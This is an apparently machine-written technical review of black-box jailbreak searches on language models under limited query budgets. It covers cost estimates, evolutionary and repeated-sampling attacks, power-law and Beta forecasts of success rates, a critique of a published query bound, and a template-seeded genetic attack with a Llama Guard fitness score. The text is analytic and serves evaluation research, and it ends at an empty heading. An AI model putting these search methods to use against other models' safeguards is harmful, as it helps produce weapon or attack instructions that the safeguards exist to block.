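# Black-box jailbreak search on a limited query budget: starting points, search methods and cost

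## The search problem and what a query costs

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, such as working instructions for a weapon. The term comes from older software, where hackers reverse-engineer a system and exploit its flaws to gain privileges they should not have (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *JailbreakZoo*). People wrote the first jailbreaks for language models by hand. A jailbreak search uses a program that sends a prompt, reads the reply and uses it to choose the next prompt. The program usually has only black-box access, which means it can send inputs and read replies but cannot see the model's weights, its gradients (the derivatives that would show which change to the input helps) or its internal scores. The target model is the model under test plus any filters its provider has added. A query is one input and its reply,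 and the query budget is the maximum number of queries a search may make.

Some of the people who run such searches want the forbidden answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that lone actors planning shootings and bombings, terrorist groups, and states running cyberattacks have already misused models. Developers search their own models so they can train against what they find or add a filter. Outside testers search models too, some professionally and some for prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 for people who jailbreak the leading companies' models.

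An attacker may need only one jailbreak, but a tester wants to know how many there are across many kinds of harm, and has to repeat the search with every new release. The 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues collected combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They picked 1,500 of these to run on four models with 360 harmful requests. Running every combination would have taken 2.16 million attempts, which they judged too expensive, so they first tried each attack on 40 requests and kept only those that worked on at least half of the requests in some area of harm. Low-cost automated searches also set a minimum standard for developers, who have little excuse for leaving open a vulnerability that almost anybody could find with one.

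### The problem in symbols

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, set the problem out in a form that fits most black-box searches. Take a harmful request *x* and a limit of *B* queries. At query number *b* the search builds a candidate prompt *p*(*b*), and the target model *T* returns a reply:

*y*(*b*) = *T*(*p*(*b*))

A judge *G*, which may be a rule, a classifier or another language model, compares the reply with the request. It returns *G*(*x*, *y*(*b*)) = 1 if the reply fulfils the harmful intent and 0 if it does not (real judges err in both directions). The search may draw on every earlier reply when it builds the next prompt, but the target model sees only the current one. The search stops at the first 1, or when it has used up all *B* queries. Its result on the request is

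*s*(*B*) = the largest *G*(*x*, *y*(*b*)) for *b* = 1, …, *B*

and the attack success rate at budget *B*, written ASR@*B*, is the average of *s*(*B*) over all the requests in the test. It can only stay level or rise as *B* grows, so a success rate means little without the budget behind it.

Even with the budget stated, ASR doesn't show how many queries each success took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success on the first query and a success on the last both count as 1, and it discounts each success by a penalty that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. He et al. report the average number of target queries alongside ASR, counting a failed request as the full *B* queries. Suppose two searches each break five requests out of ten with a budget of 20 queries per request. If one search's successes all come on the first query and the other's all come on the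 twentieth, both have an ASR of 50%, but they average 10.5 and 20 queries respectively.

Testing a candidate takes more queries when the searcher wants a universal jailbreak, a single reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. One reply can't show whether the candidate works that broadly, so the searcher has to try it on a sample of requests, and each attempt is a query.

### What a budget counts

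He et al. count target queries because every black-box attack must make them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them. They include refusals, blocked replies and warm-up queries, and they count ten replies to one batched request as ten queries. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) instead defines the query budget as calls to the target model plus calls to the attacker model (the language model that writes the candidate prompts), excluding calls to its judges. It also averages over successful jailbreaks only, which leaves out every query made for requests where the attack never succeeded. A reported figure of ten queries can therefore represent quite different amounts of access in different papers.

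The price of a query also varies. Providers generally charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so a long template costs more than a bare question. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens of every model in the process, including the attacker and judge. The total includes the hidden reasoning tokens that some models produce before they answer, which are left out of the reply but counted in the provider's usage statistics. Attacks can rank differently when token use is taken into account. When *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plotted success against mean tokens per query, some attacks were nearly as successful as the best ones but used far fewer tokens.

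To get from tokens to dollars, Timm and colleagues model an attacker who works through a pool of candidates in random order, looking for one universal jailbreak:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success

The attacker first screens each candidate on 8 requests, and gives the full test of 103 requests only to those that work on at least half. If a share *s* of candidates passes the screen, the average candidate takes 8 + *s* × (103 − 8) attempts. If one in ten passes, that is 17.5 attempts instead of 103. The number of candidates tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are in the pool. A correction raises this number when the working jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten separate tricks.

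On these assumptions, finding a universal jailbreak in July 2026 cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where the estimated cost is at least about $14,200 for any one domain. Without screening, the median cost across domains rises from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini and from $164 to $925 for Grok. The figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

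Besides querying the target, a search may call attacker models and judges. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) counted these additional calls per harmful request, excluding target queries. PAIR, in which an attacker model reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt, needed about 7 calls for writing and 8 for judging. TAP, which grows a tree of such rewrites and prunes the weak branches, needed about 39 for writing and pruning and 6 for judging. He and colleagues object to combining target queries and these other calls into a single total of computation, because equal computation can mean very unequal exposure to the provider, and outsiders can only guess how much computation a closed model uses.

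The time an attack takes depends on more than the number of queries to the target model. In *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a single attack took about 3 minutes 10 seconds. Most of that time went to three calls to a helper model on the researchers' own graphics card, which took some 50 seconds each. Three calls over the internet took about 10 seconds each. Time also depends on whether queries can be sent in parallel. A search that holds many candidates can send them all at once, within the provider's rate limits, while one that rewrites a prompt after each refusal has to wait for each response.

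Repeated hostile queries can also trigger a provider's abuse detection and lead to a warning, restricted access or a closed account, which is one reason He and colleagues treat unlimited querying as unrealistic. A developer testing its own model does not face this risk.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search is modeled on natural selection. Suppose a program has to guess a hidden six-letter word, PLANET, and after each guess receives only the number of letters in the right place. That number is the guess's fitness. The program keeps a population of guesses, say 20 strings, scores them all, and breeds a new population from them. Each such round is called a generation.

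Breeding starts with selection, which picks parents at random but favours the fitter ones. Suppose it picks PLOUGH, with two letters right, and MAGNET, with three. Crossover joins the first half of PLOUGH to the second half of MAGNET, which gives PLONET, with five right. Mutation then changes a letter at random. Changing the O to an A gives the target, PLANET, but the chance of making that change is only 1 in 150 (six positions, 25 other letters). Elitism copies the best guesses, say two of them, unchanged into the next generation so that mutation cannot lose them.

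The first generation takes 20 queries. Each later one takes 18, because the two elite guesses already have scores. After 30 more generations the program has used 20 + 30 × 18 = 560 queries, on a puzzle with about 309 million possible strings. In general, a population of *N* with *e* elites uses *N* + *G*(*N* − *e*) queries in total after *G* further generations. The saving on elites disappears if their scores are unreliable and need checking again, as they often do with a language model that can answer the same prompt in different ways. A larger population explores more in each generation but uses more queries. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an evolutionary attack on image classifiers, used a population of six.

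All of this depends on partial credit. If guesses were scored only as right or wrong, every guess but one would score zero, selection could not favour one wrong guess over another, and the program would need about 154 million guesses on average even if it never repeated itself. Jailbreak searches are close to that case because many candidates get the same refusal. A search therefore needs a fitness score finer than the judge's 0 or 1, or seeds (starting prompts) that already make some progress.

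Repeated sampling sends randomly altered versions of the same request until one works. Unlike genetic search, it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to create new ones. Other methods, such as PAIR, use an attacker model that reads the last refusal and rewrites the prompt, which takes at least one extra model call for each new prompt.

### A short history, 2018 to 2023

Before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots, researchers were concerned with query counts in attacks on image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a slight change to its pixels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defined a "query-limited setting" in which the attacker has a budget of *L* queries, and noted that the limit may be due to time or money. One commercial image filter charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so an attack that took a million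 queries cost $2,400. The paper also found that attacks needed more queries when they had less of the classifier's output. The median was 11,550 queries with the probabilities of all the labels, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone.

The leading black-box method of the time, ZOO, estimated the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time, using two queries per value. A full step on a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would have taken 536,406 queries, so in practice ZOO updated only a sample of the values. Alzantot and colleagues instead evolved disturbances with a genetic algorithm, the loop described above, which needs no gradients. On handwritten digits it needed a median of 996 queries, compared with about 2.1 million for ZOO, and its success rate was at least as high. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) also used a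 gradient-free evolutionary method in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*. Both evolutionary attacks calculated fitness from the classifier's numerical scores, which a chatbot's reply doesn't include.

Two of the same researchers helped solve this problem a year later. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, presented what was, to their knowledge, the first automated universal black-box jailbreak. Each candidate was an initially random string of 20, 40 or 60 tokens that the program appended to the harmful request. To measure fitness, they wrote the opening of a compliant reply, used a separate text-embedding model to turn that text and the target model's actual reply into vectors, and measured the angle between the two. Refusals could then get slightly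 different scores, so the program could select between candidates even when all of them were refused. To choose each parent, the program drew two candidates at random and kept the fitter. The best fifth of the population survived unchanged.

Lapid and colleagues wanted one string that worked for all requests, so they tested every candidate on 50 requests. They drew a new set of requests in each generation, so even the best candidates carried over from the previous generation had to be scored again. Over 100 generations, populations of 10, 20 and 30 used 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 queries. On requests the search had not seen, the evolved strings succeeded 91% to 99.7% of the time. With no attack, the success rate was 0.6% on Vicuna-7b and 16.3% on LLaMA2-7b-chat, the two target models. The larger budgets made almost no difference. Averaged over the settings for Vicuna, the success rate was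 94.8% with a population of 10 and 94.7% with a population of 30, so even the smallest runs probably used more queries than they needed.

Those rates are likely too high. The judge checked only that a reply had the expected opening and lacked a few refusal phrases. The paper presents one reply to a request about poisoning as a success, although the reply drifts into treating crop pests. The evolved strings were also gibberish, and Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for improbable text might catch them. Both targets were small models with open weights, which anyone could query 150,000 times without risking the loss of an account with a provider.

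## Mathematical models of how success grows with queries

The easiest search to model is repeated sampling, in which each altered version of the request has the same chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, regardless of earlier results. Models of this kind predict how ASR rises with the query budget, and researchers have used them to forecast the success rates of attacks with thousands of queries from tests with a hundred. They don't cover searches that use earlier replies to choose the next query. A theorem published in 2025 was meant to set a minimum number of queries for those searches too, but its proof contains an error.

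### Independent attempts

One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, *K* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, and the search succeeds in every other case:

chance of success within *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates the chance of at least one success when each attempt has probability *p* = 0.01 of succeeding. The chance is about 1% with one attempt, 60% with 90 and 98% with 400, although the target model is equally weak in all three cases.

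The first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, which is 100 here. When the budget is well below 100 attempts, doubling it nearly doubles the chance of success. The probability that every attempt has failed falls exponentially, halving with every 69 attempts.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

Some requests in a test set are much harder to break than others. Suppose half have *p* = 0.2 and half have *p* = 0.001, so the mean is 0.1005. The table compares this mixed set with one in which every request has *p* = 0.1005.

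| Attempts per request | ASR if every request has *p* = 0.1005 | ASR if half have 0.2 and half 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 82% |

With one attempt per request, the two sets have the same success rate. After ten attempts, the search has broken 89% of the easy requests in the mixed set and 1% of the hard ones. The next 90 attempts raise the mixed set's overall success rate by only ten percentage points, because few easy requests are left and attempts on the hard ones rarely succeed. By 1,000 attempts the search has broken 63% of the hard requests, so a tester who stopped at 100 might wrongly conclude that it had reached its limit.

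For a given mean *p*, unequal difficulty always lowers the ASR with more than one attempt. The probability that every attempt fails is a convex function of *p*, so its average over a spread of values is higher than its value at the mean.

Failed attempts also indicate how hard a request is. For a request drawn at random from the mixed set, the first attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the request is probably one of the hard ones, and the next attempt has only a 2% chance.

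### The power law in Best-of-N

Hughes, Price and colleagues ran this kind of search on a large scale in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). They repeatedly made random changes to the characters of each request, and equivalent changes to images and audio, until a reply was harmful or the budget ran out. The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With up to 10,000 altered texts per request, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

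These results don't fit a single value of *p*. ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts. If every request had the same *p*, it would be about 0.005, and ASR would pass 99% by 1,000 attempts, but measured ASR was only 78% after 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues found that the curves followed a power law fairly closely:

−log(ASR@*K*) ≈ *a* × *K*^(−α)

Here *a* and α are constants fitted separately to each model. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share of requests not yet jailbroken. In that range, under the formula, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts this share by the same factor.

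They also fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts to predict ASR at the full budget (10,000 attempts for text, 7,200 for images and audio). The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that these results are puzzling because the failure rate on any one request should fall exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. They checked each request in the Best-of-N data and found that its failure rate did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average across requests, and came from how *p* varied between them.

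The simplest example is a test set in which *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*K* over those values gives 1/(*K* + 1), a power law with α = 1, so 10% of requests remain unbroken after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Nearly all the unbroken requests have a small *p*, since a request with *p* = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unbroken after 9 attempts. After *K* attempts, the search has broken most requests with *p* well above 1/*K* and few with *p* well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with *p* below 1/*K*.

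More generally, suppose that close to zero the density of requests at each value of *p* is about *C* × *p*^(α−1), where *C* is a constant. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*K* is close to e^(−*Kp*), and averaging over requests gives

unbroken share ≈ ∫ *C* *p*^(α−1) e^(−*Kp*) d*p* = *C* Γ(α) *K*^(−α)

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and Γ(α) is a constant here. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result and, under mild conditions, its converse, which is that if the average follows a power law, the density must have this form near zero. The exponent therefore depends only on the hardest requests. A small α means many requests are almost unbreakable, so ASR rises slowly at large budgets.

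This also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues noticed on Llama 3 8B, where the failure rate fell faster than any power law. The search broke every request within the budget, so there was no group of almost unbreakable requests to produce a power law.

### Forecasts from a Beta mixture

To forecast from a small test, a researcher needs a formula for how *p* varies between requests. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. Here α governs how many requests lie near 0, and β how many lie near 1. If *p* follows this distribution, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the ASR is exactly

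ASR@*K* = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + *K*)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + *K*)]

and for large *K* it is close to

ASR@*K* ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *K*^(−α)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the mean *p* is 9%. ASR is about 74% at 100 attempts, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken.

Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and chose the α and β that made the observed numbers of successes most likely. They then extended the curve from the measured ASR at 100 attempts, using only α. Across three attacks, two target models and two judges, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

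A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, had an average error of 12.04 points. It sets *p* to zero for any request that failed on all 100 attempts, so its forecasts tend to be too low. For random character changes on GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the Beta method 89.4%, while the measured figure was 92.6%.

In Feng and colleagues' formula, a small α makes risk grow slowly with the number of attempts, although they say it makes risk grow rapidly. Suppose ASR is 80% after 100 attempts. To reach 95%, the unbroken share has to fall from 20% to 5%, a factor of four, so the number of attempts has to rise by a factor of 4^(1/α). That takes about 570 attempts in total with α = 0.8 and 3,200 with α = 0.4.

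Attacks differ in α, so which attack works better can depend on the query budget. On GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. They had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also fitted a Beta distribution in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, because they saw two problems with the usual method of fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. Ordinary regression does not account for the correlation between the points' errors, which arises because all the points come from the same attempts, or for some points being more precise than others.

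Extrapolating from the early part of a curve can also mislead. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after *K* attempts is 0.9/*K* + 0.1/*K*^0.1. The first term dominates at the start, and a straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.5% of requests will be unbroken after 1,000. The true figure is 5%, because the second term is much larger by then. Kazdan and colleagues therefore spend more of their attempts on the hardest requests, which determine the shape of the curve at large budgets. Distinguishing a request with *p* = 0.25 from one with *p* = 0.75 helps little, since both usually break within a few attempts.

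### Two challenges from 2026

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not constant. The argument uses a physics model in which a particle escapes from a trap at a rate that falls exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. Each request has a barrier of height *E*, and an attempt on it succeeds with probability *p* = e^(−*E*). If the heights are normally distributed, *p* follows a log-normal distribution. This distribution has fewer extremely small values than any power law, so the exponent keeps growing as the easier requests are jailbroken.

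In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at some point between 100 and 1,000 attempts. After that, failures fell exponentially. Other researchers had reported such a change and interpreted it as a new law, but Biroli attributes it to the size of the test set. With 400 requests, a large enough budget leaves only the hardest one, and failures on a single request fall exponentially.

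Biroli fitted the model to tests with up to 100 altered versions of each request and forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and nearly 2 for the Beta method. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods did equally well up to about 300 attempts, by which point only about one request in a thousand should still be unbroken. A Beta fit may therefore be good enough for modest extrapolation, even if the power law behind it is only approximate.

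The comparison is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about forecasting from few queries. Biroli collected 300 replies to each of the 100 altered versions, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts the forecast was meant to cover. In most runs, Biroli also added random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt inside the language model, which a black-box attacker cannot do. A smaller test with altered characters supported the same structure. The main judge was poor, because on one language model, people who checked the replies the judge had flagged found only 14% of them harmful. The log-normal model still forecast better than the Beta model when Biroli switched to stricter judges.

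The other challenge is a failed forecast in *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on models that were told to check a request before answering it. Many requests were never jailbroken, so the researchers added a group with *p* = 0 to the Beta distribution. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted curve gave an ASR of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but the measured ASR was 67.0%. Even at 1,000 attempts, the curve gave only 64.5%, which is below the ASR measured at 100. The researchers drew no conclusions about larger budgets.

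Zhang and colleagues blame the distribution of success rates, which had two peaks. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, so a single Beta curve did not fit both groups. Their fitting method may also have contributed, because it matched the curve to summary figures such as the mean and variance, which a few very easy requests can dominate. The 10,000 attempts produced only 469 successes, so no more than four requests can have broken nearly every time. Feng and colleagues' method, which uses the number of successes on each request, might have worked better.

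None of these forecasts can show whether a request is unbreakable. With a power law or an ordinary Beta distribution, the predicted ASR eventually rises to 100%, whatever the data. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N might in time break any request, but that result is already built into their formula. Adding a group with *p* = 0 allows for unbreakable requests, but 100 failures are weak evidence that a request belongs there, because 100 attempts on a request with *p* = 0.001 will all fail 90% of the time.

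### Searches that learn

All these forecasts assume that a request's *p* stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreak prompting, in which each prompt depends on earlier replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often rare failures will appear as a model handles more queries. It has the same limitation and acknowledges that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

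The success formula itself is easy to extend. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the first query succeeds, *p*₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. Then

chance of success within *K* queries = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

Small improvements compound quickly. A search whose chance of success per query stays at 0.001 has a 5% chance of succeeding within 50 queries. If each failure multiplies that chance by 1.1, the search has a 70% chance of succeeding within the same budget. The formula doesn't show whether a real search can improve that fast, which depends on how much it can learn from a refusal.

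### The bits-per-query bound

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) approach this question through information theory, measuring in bits how much a reply reveals. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A report of the outcome that is always right removes the whole bit, and one that is sometimes wrong removes less. The average reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information between the report and the outcome.

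In their framework, *T* is the property the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack succeeds, and *I* is the largest number of bits about *T* that one query can reveal. Their theorem states that an attacker who accepts a probability of failure ε needs at least this many queries:

*K* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

For ε = 1/1024, log₂(1/ε) is 10. If each query reveals a tenth of a bit, the attacker would need at least 100 queries.

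They tested the idea on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. The attacks tried to jailbreak the models, extract hidden instructions or recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. Two of the attack methods, PAIR and GCG, adapted to feedback from the model. GCG uses gradients, so it needs more than black-box access. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries.

Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the logits, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, needed about 100, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. Ilyas and colleagues had found the same pattern with image classifiers.

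Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated *I* in each setting and plotted it against the number of queries on logarithmic axes. If the number of queries is proportional to 1/*I*, the points should lie on a line with a slope of −1. For the adaptive attacks, the average slope on each model was between −1.03 and −0.97. For an attack that only paraphrased its prompts, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. That attack did not use the replies, so seeing more could not have helped it.

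### The error in the proof

A simple case shows that the theorem is wrong. Suppose *T* is equally likely to be yes or no, and the reply always reveals which. The reply carries one bit, and a single query determines *T* with no chance of error. For ε = 1/1024, however, the theorem gives a minimum of ten queries.

The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a yes-or-no property it gives

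*h*(ε) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *K* × *I*

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* at the start, which is one bit in this case. The other term, *h*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε), is the uncertainty about whether the final guess is right. Rearranging gives the correct minimum:

*K* ≥ [*H*(*T*) − *h*(ε)] / *I*

For ε = 1/1024, *h*(ε) is about 0.011, so the minimum is 0.99, or one query in practice. As ε shrinks, the minimum rises toward a limit of *H*(*T*)/*I*.

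Kaneko and Baldwin start from the same inequality. They observe that the left side is smaller than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that *K* × *I* must be at least log₂(1/ε). This conclusion omits the starting uncertainty *H*(*T*). Their two statements imply only that *K* × *I* is greater than *H*(*T*) − log₂(1/ε). In the example, that means *K* is greater than −9, which is true of any search.

The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS still contains the error. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from language models, uses the same inequality to evaluate how efficient its attack is.

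The bound can hold when the attacker is trying to recover a secret with many possible values. For *M* equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a separate result that uses Fano's inequality correctly:

*K* ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ *M* − 1] / *I*

If a hidden text has 2^100 possible values and each query reveals one bit, an attacker needs at least 99 queries for ε = 1/1024. The simpler formula gives ten, which is a valid minimum but far too low. For a yes-or-no property, *M* is 2 and the minimum is below zero. The correct result therefore gives no useful minimum for jailbreaks, where *T* is success or failure.

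Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that their bound is as tight as possible, because Abraham Wald's sequential test needs about the same number of queries. In this test, an observer adds up the evidence from each reply and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose each reply about a yes-or-no property is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each reply then carries 0.53 bits, and the theorem gives a minimum of 19 queries to get the error below 1/1024. But Wald's test reaches that error in five queries on average, by stopping when one answer is four replies ahead of the other. Even a majority vote among nine replies is accurate enough.

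Wald's test shows where a log(1/ε) term can come from. When replies are unreliable, an observer who wants more certainty has to collect more of them. But the number needed depends on how different the replies look when the answer is yes and when it is no. Statisticians measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 2.54 bits in the example. Kaneko and Baldwin assume that the divergence and the mutual information differ by at most a factor of two. Here they differ by a factor of nearly five, and the gap can be larger still, because mutual information about a yes-or-no property can't exceed one bit while the divergence has no upper limit.

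### Learning a fact and finding a prompt

Even if the proof were corrected, the bound would still apply to the wrong task. It concerns an attacker who wants to learn a fixed fact, whereas a jailbreak search looks for an input that works. The judge gives a verdict on each input, but knowing for certain that one prompt failed does not find one that works. In the PLANET puzzle, the program would still need millions of guesses even if it were told whether each one was right or wrong.

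A search can also succeed without learning anything. If half of all randomly altered prompts work, the probability that ten blind attempts all fail is 1/1,024. Nothing in one reply helps with the next prompt, so the useful information per query is zero and the theorem's minimum would be infinite. With independent attempts at a fixed *p*, the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε), as the success formula shows, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin say that an attacker with almost no information needs roughly 1/ε queries, which would be 1,024 here.

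The first version of their paper mixed the two tasks. It assumed that *T* was drawn independently for each query, which suits a success flag. The theorem, however, treats *T* as one fixed property that every reply helps to reveal. The NeurIPS version drops the assumption but keeps the theorem.

The measurements of *I* have a related problem. In the jailbreak experiments, *T* was a moderation classifier's verdict on the reply. The text of the reply already determines that verdict, so logits cannot add any information about it. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated something closer to how well a small trained network could predict success from each kind of signal. The slopes near −1 show that attacks needed fewer queries when success was easier to predict, but they do not confirm the theorem. The query counts don't depend on the theorem and are still good evidence that attackers who see more need fewer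 queries, which is one argument for hiding logits and reasoning from users.

A different calculation gives a limit that does apply to finding a prompt. Suppose the best prompt a searcher could choose without feedback has a chance *p* of working. If the searcher then receives *b* bits of feedback (one of 2^*b* possible messages) and uses it to choose a new prompt, that prompt's chance of working is at most 2^*b* × *p*. This is because a searcher without feedback could guess the message and follow the same plan, and would guess correctly one time in 2^*b*. If the informed searcher's chance were higher than 2^*b* × *p*, the guesser's would be higher than *p*, which is impossible because *p* is the best chance without feedback.

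With *p* = 0.001, a searcher needs about ten bits of feedback before success can be certain. If every failed prompt gets the same refusal, failures provide no bits, and the chance of success within *K* queries can't exceed *K* × *p*. A finer fitness score provides some bits, but they help only if the score is related to which prompts work. A better starting prompt raises *p*, and each doubling of *p* reduces the feedback needed by one bit.

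## An evolutionary search seeded with templates and surrounding text

A search needs less feedback when its starting prompts already have some chance of working. In *An evolutionary black-box framework for adversarial prompt generation in large language models*, Sun and Karafili (CODASPY, 2026) built an evolutionary search around such prompts. They surrounded a jailbreak template already in use with unrelated text. Within eight generations, the search got past Vicuna's refusals on every item in the test set. On Meta's Llama-2 with its default safety instructions, it succeeded on 24% to 30% of items. Sun and Karafili say that their starting prompts make the search more efficient, but they didn't test the effect of the prompts separately from that of evolution.

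### The three-part candidate

Each candidate has a pre-prompt, a template with the harmful request in its slot, and a post-prompt. The pre-prompt consists of random, unrelated passages from public text collections. The post-prompt is another random passage, followed by a sentence that directs the model back to the request.

Sun and Karafili expected the template to give the first generation a higher fitness than bare requests would. They also reasoned that safety training works best on inputs that look like malicious questions, so putting unrelated text in front should make the prompt look less like one. They meant the post-prompt to distract the model again and then return its attention to answering. These are guesses about how a model processes text, and the experiments don't test them.

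The ten templates are all versions of one that circulates online, and most were reworded by ChatGPT-4o. A target that has learned to refuse one will probably refuse the others, so most of the variety comes from the surrounding text.

Sun and Karafili used more surrounding text on targets that were harder to break. They don't report how many queries they made to choose the length of that text for each target. An attacker facing an unfamiliar model would have to make those queries too.

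### Two ways to evolve the candidates

Both versions of the search calculate fitness in the same way:

fitness = 0.2 × similarity + 0.8 × harmfulness + bonus

A text-embedding model measures how similar the candidate is to the original request, which discourages mutations that change what the prompt asks for. Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, provides the harmfulness score, and a scaling function then widens the differences between high scores. The bonus rewards words and list markers that are common in step-by-step answers. All of this works with black-box access.

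The genetic algorithm has a population of 10 and picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness, so a candidate that scores 0.4 is twice as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.2. Crossover then swaps whole parts, so a child might get its template from one parent and its pre-prompt and post-prompt from the other. Ten candidates with different parts allow 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Every template stays in one piece, whereas a random cut like the one in the PLANET example would join half of one template to half of another.

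Mutation then replaces, deletes or inserts a few words. It changes words in the request half as often as other words. The best candidate goes into the next generation unchanged.

The evolution strategy has no crossover, so unlike the genetic algorithm, it cannot combine parts of different candidates. Instead, it searches near the two fittest candidates found so far. In each generation it makes 14 mutated copies of them, then keeps the best two from the parents and copies together. It also changes more words per copy than the genetic algorithm does.

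Both versions add new candidates after each generation, 10 in the genetic algorithm and 7 in the evolution strategy. The new candidates compete for places in the population, which stays the same size.

### The query budget

Each fitness score takes one query to the target model. Eight generations of 10 candidates take 80 queries per request, and eight generations of 14 take 112. These totals exclude newcomers, which also need scores to compete. If the search scores every newcomer added after each of the first seven generations, the totals rise to 150 and 161. The published pseudocode omits the step that adds newcomers, so the maximum is uncertain.

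Many searches ended well before the maximum, because the program stopped as soon as a reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Sun and Karafili mention 253,167 fitness evaluations. If these cover the main experiment, with 574 items, five target settings and two algorithms, each search used about 44 evaluations on average.

They chose the limit of eight after running both algorithms for 64 generations on one difficult item with Llama-2. Fitness improved early and then stayed flat for longer and longer stretches. A test on one item is weak evidence for a limit that applied to all 574 items.

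The plotted fitness values lie between roughly 0.1 and 0.24, which also casts doubt on the score. Similarity alone can contribute up to 0.2, and one bonus word adds 0.1, so a search could reach these values even if Llama Guard rated every reply harmless. In that case, selection would mainly favour candidates that resemble the bare request, which Llama-2 nearly always refuses with its default instructions. The score would then guide the search least on the hardest items.

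### Results on five target settings

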